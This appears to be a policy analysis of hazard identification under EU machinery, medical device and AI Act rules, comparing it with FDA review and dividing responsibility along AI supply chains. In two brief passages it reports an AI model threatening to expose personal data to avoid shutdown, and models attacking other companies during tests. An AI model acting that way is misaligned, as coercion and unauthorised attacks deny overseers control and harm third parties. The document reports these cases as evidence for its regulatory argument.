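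Manufacturers must consider these lists, but the general method still requires them to identify the known and foreseeable hazards of their own device. If a firm adds a new anaesthetic to its filler, it has to analyse that anaesthetic even where the Commission's list gives it little help. Trilokekar and Sutch point out that a filler with both a medical and a cosmetic purpose has to meet both sets of requirements.

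The artery example shows how several parties can contribute to one row of a cosmetic filler's risk file. The device and its remedies are hypothetical.

| Part of the row | Entry for the filler | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Damage to blood vessels, blindness | The Commission names both |
| Factors to consider | Injection site, technique, quantity, force on the plunger | The Commission names them, and the manufacturer supplies the values for its product |
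| Hazardous situation | The needle tip is in an artery beside the nose when the practitioner presses the plunger | The manufacturer |
| Estimate | Severity and probability of blindness | The manufacturer, from tests and clinical evidence |
| Control through design | A gel that an enzyme can dissolve, and a blunt tube in the box | The manufacturer |
| Control through information | Training for practitioners, and a label that restricts use to trained professionals | The Commission requires both, and the manufacturer provides them |
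| Check | Tests linked to the number of this risk | The notified body |

The Commission names the general harm, but only someone who knows the particular gel and needle can work out how they could cause it. A manufacturer that only copied "blindness" into its file would have named the risk without learning how to prevent it.

Certain high-risk implants go through an extra consultation with an expert panel, and Trilokekar and Sutch describe one such consultation on a cosmetic filler. The panel gave no formal opinion because the filler was not novel and its clinical risks were known. But the points it raised included the risk of blindness or stroke from injections into blood vessels, around the nose or between the eyebrows. The Commission's list of 23 entries includes blindness and damage to blood vessels but not stroke. A careful manufacturer would probably find stroke anyway by following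 the effects of a blocked artery, so the example is modest evidence that it helps to have several people look at the same product.

### The price of a central list

The Commission's approach took a long time to put into practice. Parliament and the Council adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, but the rules for these products were to apply only once the Commission had issued common specifications, which it did in December 2022. BSI could not certify these products before then. Trilokekar and Sutch add that, after a further amendment in 2023, products already lawfully on sale can have until the end of 2028 or 2029 to comply fully, if their manufacturers meet certain conditions.

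The Commission could also write lists only for products it knew about. It wrote none for contact lenses that contain an antenna or a microchip, because it had no information that anyone was selling them in the EU. It also had too little information to draw up specifications for some other items that people put into or onto the eye. These gaps are understandable, since a regulator that guessed at the hazards of an unfamiliar product could send manufacturers looking in the wrong place. But they mean that the maker of a new kind of product gets the least help from the lists.

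The Commission can also respond to a risk by raising the level of outside review. When it published the lists, it moved brain-stimulation equipment into class III, RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports. A higher class subjects the manufacturer's analysis to closer scrutiny but does not identify any new hazard. This may be the more practical response when a regulator suspects that a product is dangerous but does not yet know all the reasons.

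### The American routes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also identifies risks for particular types of device. A company with a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, and no suitable older device to compare it with, may request De Novo classification. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new category and publishes the health risks it has identified, along with the controls for each. The company still analyses its own device and supplies much of the evidence. Companies that later make the same type of device can start from the FDA's published list.

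Under another route, called the 510(k) after a section of US law, the company compares its device with one already legally on the market. The FDA checks whether the two have the same intended use and, if their technology differs, whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new plastic case for a thermometer would probably raise few questions, but using a camera to estimate temperature from a distance might raise several, such as how well the device works through glasses or in bright sunlight.

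Comparing a new device with an older one saves the company and the FDA from starting again each time. But because the comparison focuses on what has changed, a hazard that everyone overlooked in the older device may also go unnoticed in the new one. The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar problem with the sensors it inherited from an earlier model.

### Who can add to the manufacturer's analysis

The European and American regimes both leave the manufacturer to analyse the risks of its own device, but let outsiders add to that analysis. A regulator can publish risks for a whole type of device, a notified body can demand another test, and a doctor can report an unexpected injury. The manufacturer then has to work out what this information means for its product.

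Most of these additions draw on experience with similar products. The Commission could name 23 hazards and harms for fillers because practitioners had already injected many people with them, but it could say nothing specific about a contact lens with a microchip. Outside contributions are therefore likely to be most useful for familiar products with a clear purpose. When a product is new, or people use it for purposes its maker never stated, outsiders have fewer past injuries to learn from and the manufacturer has a weaker starting point for its analysis.

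## How do open-ended uses change the division of responsibility?

The laws on machines and medical devices start from the purpose that the maker states for its product. That purpose keeps the list of hazards manageable, defines what a reviewer should check, and helps settle who is responsible.

The table saw illustrates all three. The firm sells it for cutting boards, so its engineers study wood dust and flying offcuts and don't need to study what the blade would do to stone. An examiner can test the specimen on boards and know the test is relevant. If a workshop later converts the saw to cut stone and sells it, EU product rules can treat the converted saw as a new product for which the workshop is responsible.

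What counts as misuse also depends on the tool's purpose. Sawing round logs is misuse of a saw made for boards but ordinary use of one made for firewood.

A developer that offers a chat assistant for every kind of question has not limited the assistant's intended uses. It cannot assess hazards use by use, because customers keep finding new uses. It also has trouble defining misuse, since someone who asks the assistant whether two painkillers are safe together is using it as intended.

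Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose. Reviewers therefore have no baseline against which to judge a new use or a later change. They could test a general-purpose assistant on a thousand tasks without knowing whether those were the right tasks to test.

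Responsibility is also less certain because the customer now chooses the purpose after the sale. An AI agent, a system that can plan and act through other software, may serve a purpose that nobody chose. Schnurr considers an agent that has access to an organisation's information systems and takes on part of a sensitive task, although no one deployed it for that task.

### Use and capability in the AI Act

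The AI Act classifies finished systems mainly by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

High-risk systems face the Act's most demanding requirements. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Legislators have therefore decided in advance which uses are dangerous enough to regulate, and the Commission can add to the list. The provider still has to identify the hazards of its own system.

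Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider then estimates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds any that it discovers after the sale, and takes measures against them. The method resembles that of ISO 14971, with fundamental rights added. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

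This works fairly well for a tool with a clear purpose. The provider of software that ranks job applicants can ask what would happen to a parent with a two-year gap in their CV, or to someone whose degree has an unfamiliar name. It can then test the software with such CVs.

Most providers assess their own systems. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside conformity assessment body, according to the Council of the European Union's published text. A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk although its use is listed, for instance because the system only prepares material for a later assessment. A market surveillance authority may disagree, but usually only after the system is on the market. The law therefore does not require anyone outside the company to read the risk analysis for the applicant-ranking software before the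 sale.

A chat assistant that can rank applicants but has no stated purpose of doing so is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would determine its intended purpose from everything the provider publishes about it. If the provider presents the assistant as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would take the intended purpose to include them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements show a recruiter using the assistant.

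The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and points out that many providers advertise theirs for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. *Doctor Chatbot* (Hauglid and Mahler, 2023) reported that legislators were already discussing a similar rule while they negotiated the Act. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

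Under the draft rule, a provider can accept the high-risk classification and carry out an Article 9 analysis for hiring, exams, credit and every other listed use it has not excluded. Alternatively, it can clearly exclude those uses in all its materials, which is probably much cheaper. If most providers exclude them, they will do few new hazard analyses, and the rule will mainly shift the work to their customers.

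Nobody has to do this work yet, because the Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law came into force three days after its publication on 24 July.

Under the Act, the developer of one of the most advanced general-purpose models has to assess systemic risks because of what the model can do, even if it advertises the model only for a simple task like writing birthday cards. But the rules on systemic risks and high-risk uses can both fail to cover harm from everyday questions. Bad advice about painkillers, for example, is probably not a systemic risk, since weaker models also give it, and advising people about painkillers is not in itself a listed high-risk use.

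The Omnibus takes a different approach to sexual images by banning companies from marketing systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies where making such material is the system's intended purpose. According to the Council of the European Union, it also applies where the system's design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could write this rule because they could describe the harm precisely, which would be much harder to do for every harm a general-purpose model might cause.

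### One model, from the developer to the job applicant

One of Schnurr's hypothetical cases shows how responsibility moves when a developer's product becomes part of another company's product. A developer builds a general-purpose model and offers it to businesses in a chat system. A software firm licenses the system and turns it into a recruiting tool, which combines a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared instruction. The model returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Suppose a retailer then buys the tool to hire shop assistants.

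Each party has different information about the hazards:

| Party | What it knows or controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, safeguards inside the model, earlier test results | That this customer ranks CVs, and for which jobs |
| Software firm | The prepared instruction, the intended use, tests on sample CVs | What the model learned in training about career breaks |
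| Retailer | The vacancies, the applicants, whether a manager reads beyond the top five names | How the tool arrives at a ranking |
| Applicant | Their own qualifications and the rejection | Whether the tool rejected similar people |

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) proposes dividing duties according to who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who is able to act. A developer can foresee that its model might produce disinformation, for example, but only the organisation using the finished system can make sure a person is there to step in.

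Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe a similar division in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue that developers have more technical expertise and resources, while downstream companies better understand the setting where the model is used. Some risks are best dealt with once, inside the model. For example, if a model tends to repeat private data from its training, the developer can reduce that tendency for everyone. Otherwise, hundreds of downstream firms would each have to build their own filter.

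Under Article 25 of the Act, the software firm becomes responsible as the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose on the Annex III list. This applies even if the firm has not changed the model. Article 25 also makes a company the provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

Another of Schnurr's cases could trigger the last of these rules. A retailer's personnel department reconfigures a hiring tool to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The retailer would probably become the provider of the altered system and have to arrange a new conformity assessment. It would then have to identify the hazards of video analysis, even though it had bought the tool as a finished product.

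A modification counts as substantial only if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The original provider therefore has some influence over who is responsible later. Schnurr calls the scope of that first assessment a strategic choice, because if the provider describes a wide range of future changes, fewer later modifications will count as substantial. An AI provider may therefore be tempted to describe future changes too broadly, unlike the maker of a saw, who may be tempted to describe its use too narrowly.

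Several everyday changes are hard to classify. The retailer might use a setting provided by the software firm to lower the score that applicants need for the shortlist. The software firm might replace the underlying model with a newer version that makes quite different predictions. Neither change alters the stated purpose, but either may change who gets interviews.

Responsibility is even less clear when nobody builds a recruiting tool, for example if the retailer gives every employee a general chat assistant and the personnel staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use makes the retailer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer, although he alone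 is responsible for its content. His worry still seems justified, because a personnel department is not equipped to analyse the hazards of a language model. But with a high threshold, the assistant could disadvantage the same applicants as a purpose-built tool without anyone having to carry out an Article 9 analysis of it.

Once the software firm becomes the provider of that particular system, the developer is no longer its provider but must still cooperate. According to the Council of the European Union, cooperation under the amended Article 25 includes, where relevant, documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. If the developer knows that its model tends to favour whichever CV comes first, it should tell the software firm, which can then shuffle the CVs.

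Developers have to report only "known" limitations, so a developer that never studied how its model ranks people has no such limitation to report. The firms downstream then aren't told about hazards the developer missed. Technical access gives the software firm a chance to find the problem itself, if it thinks to look.

The developer can also avoid this duty altogether by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Under the draft guidelines, the same kind of exclusion would help the developer stay out of the high-risk class. A firm that ignores the exclusion becomes the responsible provider and loses its claim to the developer's help under this rule.

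Two other duties reduce this effect. Developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation for the companies that build on them, whether or not the exclusion applies. The provider of a high-risk system must also make a written agreement with suppliers of models, tools and components about the information and technical access it needs. The Act does not specify what happens when a very small software firm has to negotiate that agreement with one of the world's largest companies.

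### Risks that nobody in the chain can see

Even if every party analysed its own product perfectly, nobody would identify some of the hazards. Gardhouse and colleagues use the term "many-hands problem" for cases where knowledge, control and responsibility are spread over so many participants that none of them understands the whole situation.

Schnurr gives a hypothetical example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first gives each patient a risk score before surgery. The second uses that score when suggesting how much anaesthetic to give, and the third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The fourth helps allocate beds, based partly on the third system's warnings.

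The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now means something different. A patient who would have scored "high" last month may score "medium" today and get a less sensitive alarm, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Each vendor may have analysed its own product correctly, because each product's intended purpose ends where the next one begins.

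An agent's tools can create similar gaps. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of these tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. They also describe a simulation by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which the model had a broad goal and access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that managers planned to shut the model down, and it threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. The hazard came from the combination of the model, the goal and the inbox, so a company that makes email software would be unlikely to have identified it.

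Another kind of hidden risk comes from many similar deployments. Imagine ten retailers in one city, each with a recruiting tool that wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the probability that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is

(1/10)^10 = 1 in 10 billion.

If all ten tools use the same model and it makes the same mistake every time, the probability is 1 in 10. These figures are invented, and the probability for real retailers would fall somewhere in between because they advertise different jobs and choose different settings. But in both cases every retailer would see an error rate of 10 per cent. Only someone who could compare the retailers would find that one group of people could not get work at any of them.

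The developer is best placed to suspect a pattern across the whole market, since it knows how many customers share its model, but it may not know what they use it for. The provider of a single recruiting tool could argue that it cannot reduce such a pattern through its own design, and that Article 9 therefore does not cover the pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU should pool the information it already collects under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. That would help only if the companies had recorded the right facts.

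### Medicine without a medical purpose

Medicine is a good test of these rules because the law on medical devices already requires careful hazard analysis. Whether that law applies to a piece of software depends on what the maker intends the software to be used for.

Hauglid and Mahler explain that software is not a medical device in the EU if its intended use is too generic. To qualify, the use must also concern individual patients, according to official guidance. The developer of a general assistant can therefore stay outside the Medical Device Regulation, while a smaller company that puts the same model into an app for checking tablets would need a full risk file.

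Hauglid and Mahler also looked at products closer to the boundary. A chatbot that offers therapy must respond properly to signs of suicide risk and not suggest alcohol as a remedy for depression. Yet they found that it might fall into the AI Act's lowest risk class and escape the Act's main safety requirements. They were also uncertain whether software that writes up patients' records automatically is a medical device. They analysed the proposed Act in 2023, so their conclusions may not all apply to the final version. But the final Act keeps the link they criticised, under which a medical AI product is high-risk only if device law already requires an outside assessment.

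The 2026 changes leave most of this gap open. The draft guidelines on broad marketing interpret the AI Act, so they do not by themselves make a general chatbot a medical device. For medical devices that need an outside assessment, the Act's high-risk requirements apply from August 2028.

A company that deliberately adapts a language model for doctors has a medical purpose and must analyse the hazards, but it may struggle to keep the model within that purpose. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, illustrate this with an imaginary tool for detecting lung cancer.

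A family doctor uploads a patient's records and chest X-ray to an AI tool and asks whether they suggest cancer. The maker intends the tool to help doctors decide on referrals for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms, but not for use in emergencies or for choosing the next treatment. So far the maker can start from the intended use and follow the usual steps, which Onitiu and colleagues call "forward-walking".

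But another doctor asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess, and the model answers that too. In practice, doctors are now using the tool for lung disease in general. The maker's statement about cancer no longer describes that use, so the rest of the risk file no longer matches it either.

Estimating the risk is also difficult. Suppose the model sometimes adds symptoms that are not in the patient's records and then suggests the wrong disease. The maker cannot easily estimate how often this will happen, because it depends on what doctors ask and how they phrase it. If the maker assumes that every error causes the worst possible harm, the tool may look too dangerous to sell, but rating the errors as low severity may lead the maker to accept too much risk.

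Further training can remove some errors and leave others. Human reviewers can penalise an obviously false statement, but a correct description of pneumonia is harder to catch in an answer about a patient who does not have it. Google's Med-PaLM models, which Onitiu and colleagues discuss, answered medical exam questions, but even good scores do not show which doctor should use a model, for which patients and in what setting.

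Onitiu and colleagues suggest that the maker should walk backwards. It would start by asking what the model can do within a particular language task, such as answering questions, and which intended uses follow from that. For the lung tool this involves the following work:

- The maker tests which questions the tool can answer usefully, how doctors need to phrase them and whether the answers meet a real clinical need. It might find that the tool handles referrals for suspected cancer well but becomes unreliable with open questions about lung disease.
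- It records what each safety measure improves and what it leaves unsolved. Incomplete patient notes can make inventions more frequent, so the maker might require certain information before the model answers.
- It plans for errors that will continue after release. Options include monitoring in real time, a separate system that checks the model's statements, and written limits on how far use may drift before the maker has to reassess the tool.

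The maker uses these findings to write a narrower intended use, then continues with the ordinary steps of risk management. The method is meant to supplement the existing framework. Its main advantage is that the maker would discover the abscess question while still able to restrict the tool.

Onitiu and colleagues work from an imagined device, so their paper does not show how many hazards a real manufacturer would find this way. They also acknowledge that the method needs cooperation from the whole supply chain, because the maker of a medical tool may know little about how someone else trained the underlying model. The method applies only to companies that claim a medical purpose, so the developer of the general assistant has no risk file to walk backwards through.

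### Would review by a regulator transfer to general-purpose models?

A regulator could examine general-purpose models before sale, as the FDA examines many medical devices. Parts of that system would transfer easily. The regulator could demand the developer's evidence, order further tests and collect incident reports without knowing every use of the model. It could also publish the risks it found so that later developers could use the findings.

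The FDA's routes to market would be harder to copy. The 510(k) route relies on comparing intended uses. A developer could truthfully say that its old and new models are both for general assistance, and the reviewer would learn nothing from the comparison. The review would then depend on whether the technical differences raised new safety questions, which means finding out what the new model can do. A De Novo list of health risks needs a recognisable type of device, and "software that can do many things" is too broad a type for a useful list.

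Medical reviewers weigh risks and benefits that mostly affect the same patients. With a general-purpose model, a programmer may save an hour a day while a criminal uses the same ability to attack a hospital. A reviewer would have to weigh one group's gains against another's losses without yet knowing how the model will be used.

A more basic objection is that a hazard analysis needs a defined operating context. A spinning blade is dangerous because hands come near it, and advice to take two tablets may be harmless for one patient and fatal for another. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related point that an agent's risks depend on its environment, the tools it can reach and the permissions it has. If this objection is right, a reviewer can properly assess the recruiting tool or the lung tool but can say very little about the model inside them.

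One reply is that the analysis can start from a capability and a threat scenario. The *Code of Practice* partly takes this approach. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, developers identify systemic risks from a model's capabilities and how these are likely to appear in use, and they also test the model with tools attached. The scenario supplies the missing context, such as an attacker with little training who wants to shut down a water company's pumps. An evaluator can then measure how much the model helps with each step of the attack without knowing whether customers bought the model to write letters or check invoices.

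Anthropic's email simulation supports this reply. The developer could not know which companies would connect its model to an inbox, so it invented a company and found hazardous behaviour that no statement of purpose would have suggested. The simulation showed that the behaviour is possible, but one fictional company cannot show how often it would occur in real ones.

Scenario writing works best for severe harms that an analyst can describe in a few steps. It is much less practical for the everyday harms of a model with millions of users, because somebody would have to write scenarios about career breaks, painkillers, exam marking and thousands of other things, and would need to know enough about hiring, pharmacy and teaching to get them right. Scenario writers can also overlook a danger as easily as people who compile any other kind of hazard list.

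Results from one setting may not hold in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", the system did much better in Anthropic's offices. But when the same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

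Although two offices are a small sample and the losses were trivial, the developer's own test poorly predicted what happened when other people used the system for the same task. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully anticipate the risks that arise once someone combines a model with particular tools and a setting, so the analysis has to continue after deployment. The companies that deploy the system will often be the first to see a new hazard, and the developer can add it to its own list only if they notice and report it.

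## Who identifies the risks under the laws now in force?

In the European Union, the developer of an advanced general-purpose model identifies its systemic risks, and the European Commission can challenge the result. Article 55 of the AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to evaluate the model "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, an organised attempt to find the model's weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources.

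Article 55 does not specify which risks a developer must study, such as biological weapons or election interference. The developer chooses, and no one outside the company has to approve its choice before release. By contrast, a notified body must approve a vehicle lift.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

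The voluntary Code of Practice sets out the detailed procedure for identifying systemic risks. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed it, and Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In practice, the Code therefore determines how most systemic risks are identified.

### The two tracks of the Code

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the procedure in Measure 2.1 of the *Code of Practice* as having two tracks. In one, the developer works out for itself which risks are systemic. In the other, it adopts four risks that the Code specifies.

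The developer's own analysis has three steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. The Code gives it five types to start from: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It must also draw on a set of examples, which range from major accidents and public mental health to discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and the concentration of power.
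2. It analyses the nature and the sources of each risk. The nature includes the three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk and the six contributing characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility. For the sources, the Code offers a catalogue of 37 entries: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies (discriminatory bias is one) and 13 features of how people release and use the model.
3. It decides, on the basis of that analysis, which of the risks are systemic. Only these go on to the later stages.

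Outsiders can influence the first step, mainly by supplying evidence. The developer has to gather information that does not depend on its own model, and the Code suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels and surveys of vulnerable groups. The developer must also consider what it knows about its model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses.

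The developer must also take into account any relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, and other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the international network of AI safety institutes. The Scientific Panel is a body of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

"Take into account" is a fairly weak obligation. If the panel warned that long conversations with chatbots can worsen eating disorders, a developer that ignored the warning would break its commitment under the Code, but one that considered it and concluded that the risk was not systemic would not, even if every member of the panel disagreed. The panel has also had little time to issue warnings. It had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission began enforcing the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency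 requirements* (2026).

The four specified risks, from CBRN weapons to harmful manipulation, do not go through the three steps, so a signatory cannot remove them from its list by arguing that they don't apply. If cheap models can one day find flaws in power grid software, cyber offence will stay on every signatory's list, even if it is no longer specific to the most advanced models. A risk that a developer identified through its own analysis could drop off the list once it was no longer specific to those models.

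For each specified risk, the Code also requires the developer to define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Adding a fifth specified risk would require revising the Code. The chairs of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A new risk could therefore stay off the mandatory list for a long time, and meanwhile each developer would decide how to treat it based on its own analysis.

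### Scenarios within a mandatory risk

After naming the systemic risks, the developer has to complete the identification by writing "appropriate" scenarios for each one under Measure 2.2. It chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them.

The *Code of Practice* describes cyber offence, for example, as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A scenario for this risk might involve a beginner who wants to shut down a water company, an experienced criminal group that uses the model to attack two hundred companies at once instead of five, or a model that attacks a company nobody asked it to attack. A developer that wrote only the first scenario would measure how much the model helps beginners and could report a reassuring result, while learning very little about the other two.

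The scenarios also affect how the developer tests. Its evaluators must be at least as skilled at getting the most out of the model as the attackers in the scenario. If those attackers are all beginners, the evaluators have less reason to spend weeks building the specialised tools that a professional group would use.

The third scenario has already happened in some form. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both had to admit that their software had attacked other companies during test runs. These attacks fall under headings that were already mandatory, so a developer can have the right heading on its list and still fail to prevent the harm. The attacks do not show which scenarios either company had written.

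### How intimate images could drop off the list

Non-consensual intimate images are a useful test of the developer's own analysis because the *Code of Practice* names them as an example of risks from illegal and harmful content. A signatory therefore has to draw on that example when it compiles the first list.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can edit photographs. A user could upload a classmate's holiday picture and ask for a nude version. The developer puts the risk on its list, under fundamental rights, and moves on to the contributing characteristics:

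| Characteristic in the Code | Intimate images |
|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Partly. Better models make more convincing images, but a crude one can already humiliate someone |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes. With more users, more people are likely to try |
| Develops quickly | Yes. An image can go round a school in an afternoon |
| Triggers other risks | Possibly, for example blackmail |
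| Is hard to reverse | Yes. The victim cannot find and delete every copy |
| Allows a few people to cause disproportionate damage | Yes. One user can make images of hundreds of people |

This looks like a strong case for keeping the risk. The developer could also fairly easily accept that two of the three essential conditions are met. If millions of people use the model, the effect on fundamental rights may well be significant, and every photo app built on the model could spread the same problem.

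The remaining condition is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer can point out that older and smaller models also produce such images. It could then conclude that the risk is real and serious but not systemic, and remove it from consideration.

After that, the Code would not require the developer to write a scenario for these images, test how easily the model makes them or decide how much of the risk is acceptable. The developer would also not have to invite independent evaluators to examine them, since the Code requires external evaluation only for the systemic risks on the list. The EU's separate ban on AI systems that make such images could still apply, but it covers finished systems and does not require the developer to include the risk in its assessment of the model.

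The developer's conclusion can be challenged because "specific" has at least two possible meanings. It may mean that only the most advanced models create the risk, in which case intimate images fail the test. It may also mean that the most advanced models make the risk considerably worse. Intimate images could then pass if a model can turn one photograph into a convincing video, even though older models can produce a crude still image.

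The Code's treatment of the specified risks fits the second meaning better. It describes cyber offence and CBRN weapons partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" or significantly increasing the damage an attacker can do. People could attack computers long before language models existed, so these phrases refer to how much a model adds. A developer that applied the same reasoning to intimate images would have to compare its model with existing tools before it could drop the risk.

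The Code also makes it harder to drop a risk without a record. Signatories agree to interpret the appendix on systemic risks in good faith when in doubt, and to keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment that the AI Office can ask for. The public sees less, because developers publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Someone who appears in one of these images may therefore never find out that the developer considered the problem and set it aside.

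### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice let developers choose whether to assess a range of risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven of the MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a letter that assessing these risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

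The letter went to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, in March 2025. Some of the seven had left Parliament by then. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the EU's member states during Spain's presidency of the Council, also signed it. They wrote that the negotiators had never intended to make these risks optional, and that a code of practice could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed.

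Their legal argument was that the draft had confused the criteria for deciding which models the rules cover with the criteria for deciding which risks a developer must assess. They accepted that a model can come under the rules because of its high-impact capabilities, or because of its size and reach. But once a model is covered, they argued, its developer has to assess all the systemic risks it may pose, including those to fundamental rights, without applying a further test of significance.

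They got part of what they wanted in the final Code, published that July. Every signatory has to start from five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and the examples include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. Harmful manipulation, one of the four specified risks, also covers some threats to democracy. But after considering a risk such as discrimination, a signatory can still remove it from its list if it concludes that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models.

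The wording of the Act supports this outcome. Article 55 refers to "systemic risks", which the Act defines as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) likewise concludes that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, even for classifying a model. On this reading, a very capable model would come under the rules only if it also presented a systemic risk as the Act defines it.

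The negotiators can cite the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. Recital 110 gives harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy as examples of systemic risks, and none of these is unique to the most advanced models. Recitals help to interpret an article but cannot override it, so they are weaker evidence than the definition itself.

The stronger point on their side is that the Act also refers to reach. Suppose a model gives unfair advice about benefits to one in every thousand people who ask. If a thousand people ask, it misleads one of them. If 100 million ask, it misleads

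100,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 100,000 people.

The figures are invented. The model is equally capable in both cases, and only the number of users changes. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study in the publications repository of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats bias as this kind of systemic risk, which becomes relevant when many people use a model. It proposes a way to measure reach that the Commission can use when classifying models. If the Commission can bring a model under the rules because so many people use it, it seems odd to let the developer leave out the risks that come from such wide use.

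The Code's reading is probably closer to the Act's text, while the negotiators' reading is probably closer to what they intended. Carey argues more generally that the Act leaves the uncertainty about systemic risk unresolved and builds it into the law as a flexible category. That flexibility is useful when nobody knows what the next model will do, but it also lets a developer choose the interpretation that requires less work.

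Theodoros Karathanasis asks in a paper whether developers will exploit this ambiguity. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, an announcement by his research group, Chair AI Regulation, summarises his criticism that terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact" can leave readers unsure where a risk comes from and how large its effect on the EU market must be.

When enforcement began, the European Commission's list of the risks of large-scale harm that developers must address included "threats to fundamental rights" directly after the four specified risks. A reader could easily take this for a fifth mandatory risk, but the Code has only four.

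### Does following the Code settle the matter?

A developer that follows Measure 2.1 carefully may still have its list of risks faulted afterwards. The Commission encouraged developers to sign the Code by promising them a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. But the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and it neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it, according to Arab48.

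The *Code of Practice* serves as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but its objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. Signatories benefit from a known method and a familiar format for their evidence, but the Commission can still find that they missed a systemic risk.

The AI Office could also reduce the developer's room for interpretation in advance by publishing guidance on what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means. Signatories agree to read the safety chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so they would have to apply it when they filter their lists. The guidance would affect many risks at once and bind signatories far more firmly than a warning about a single risk, which they only have to take into account.

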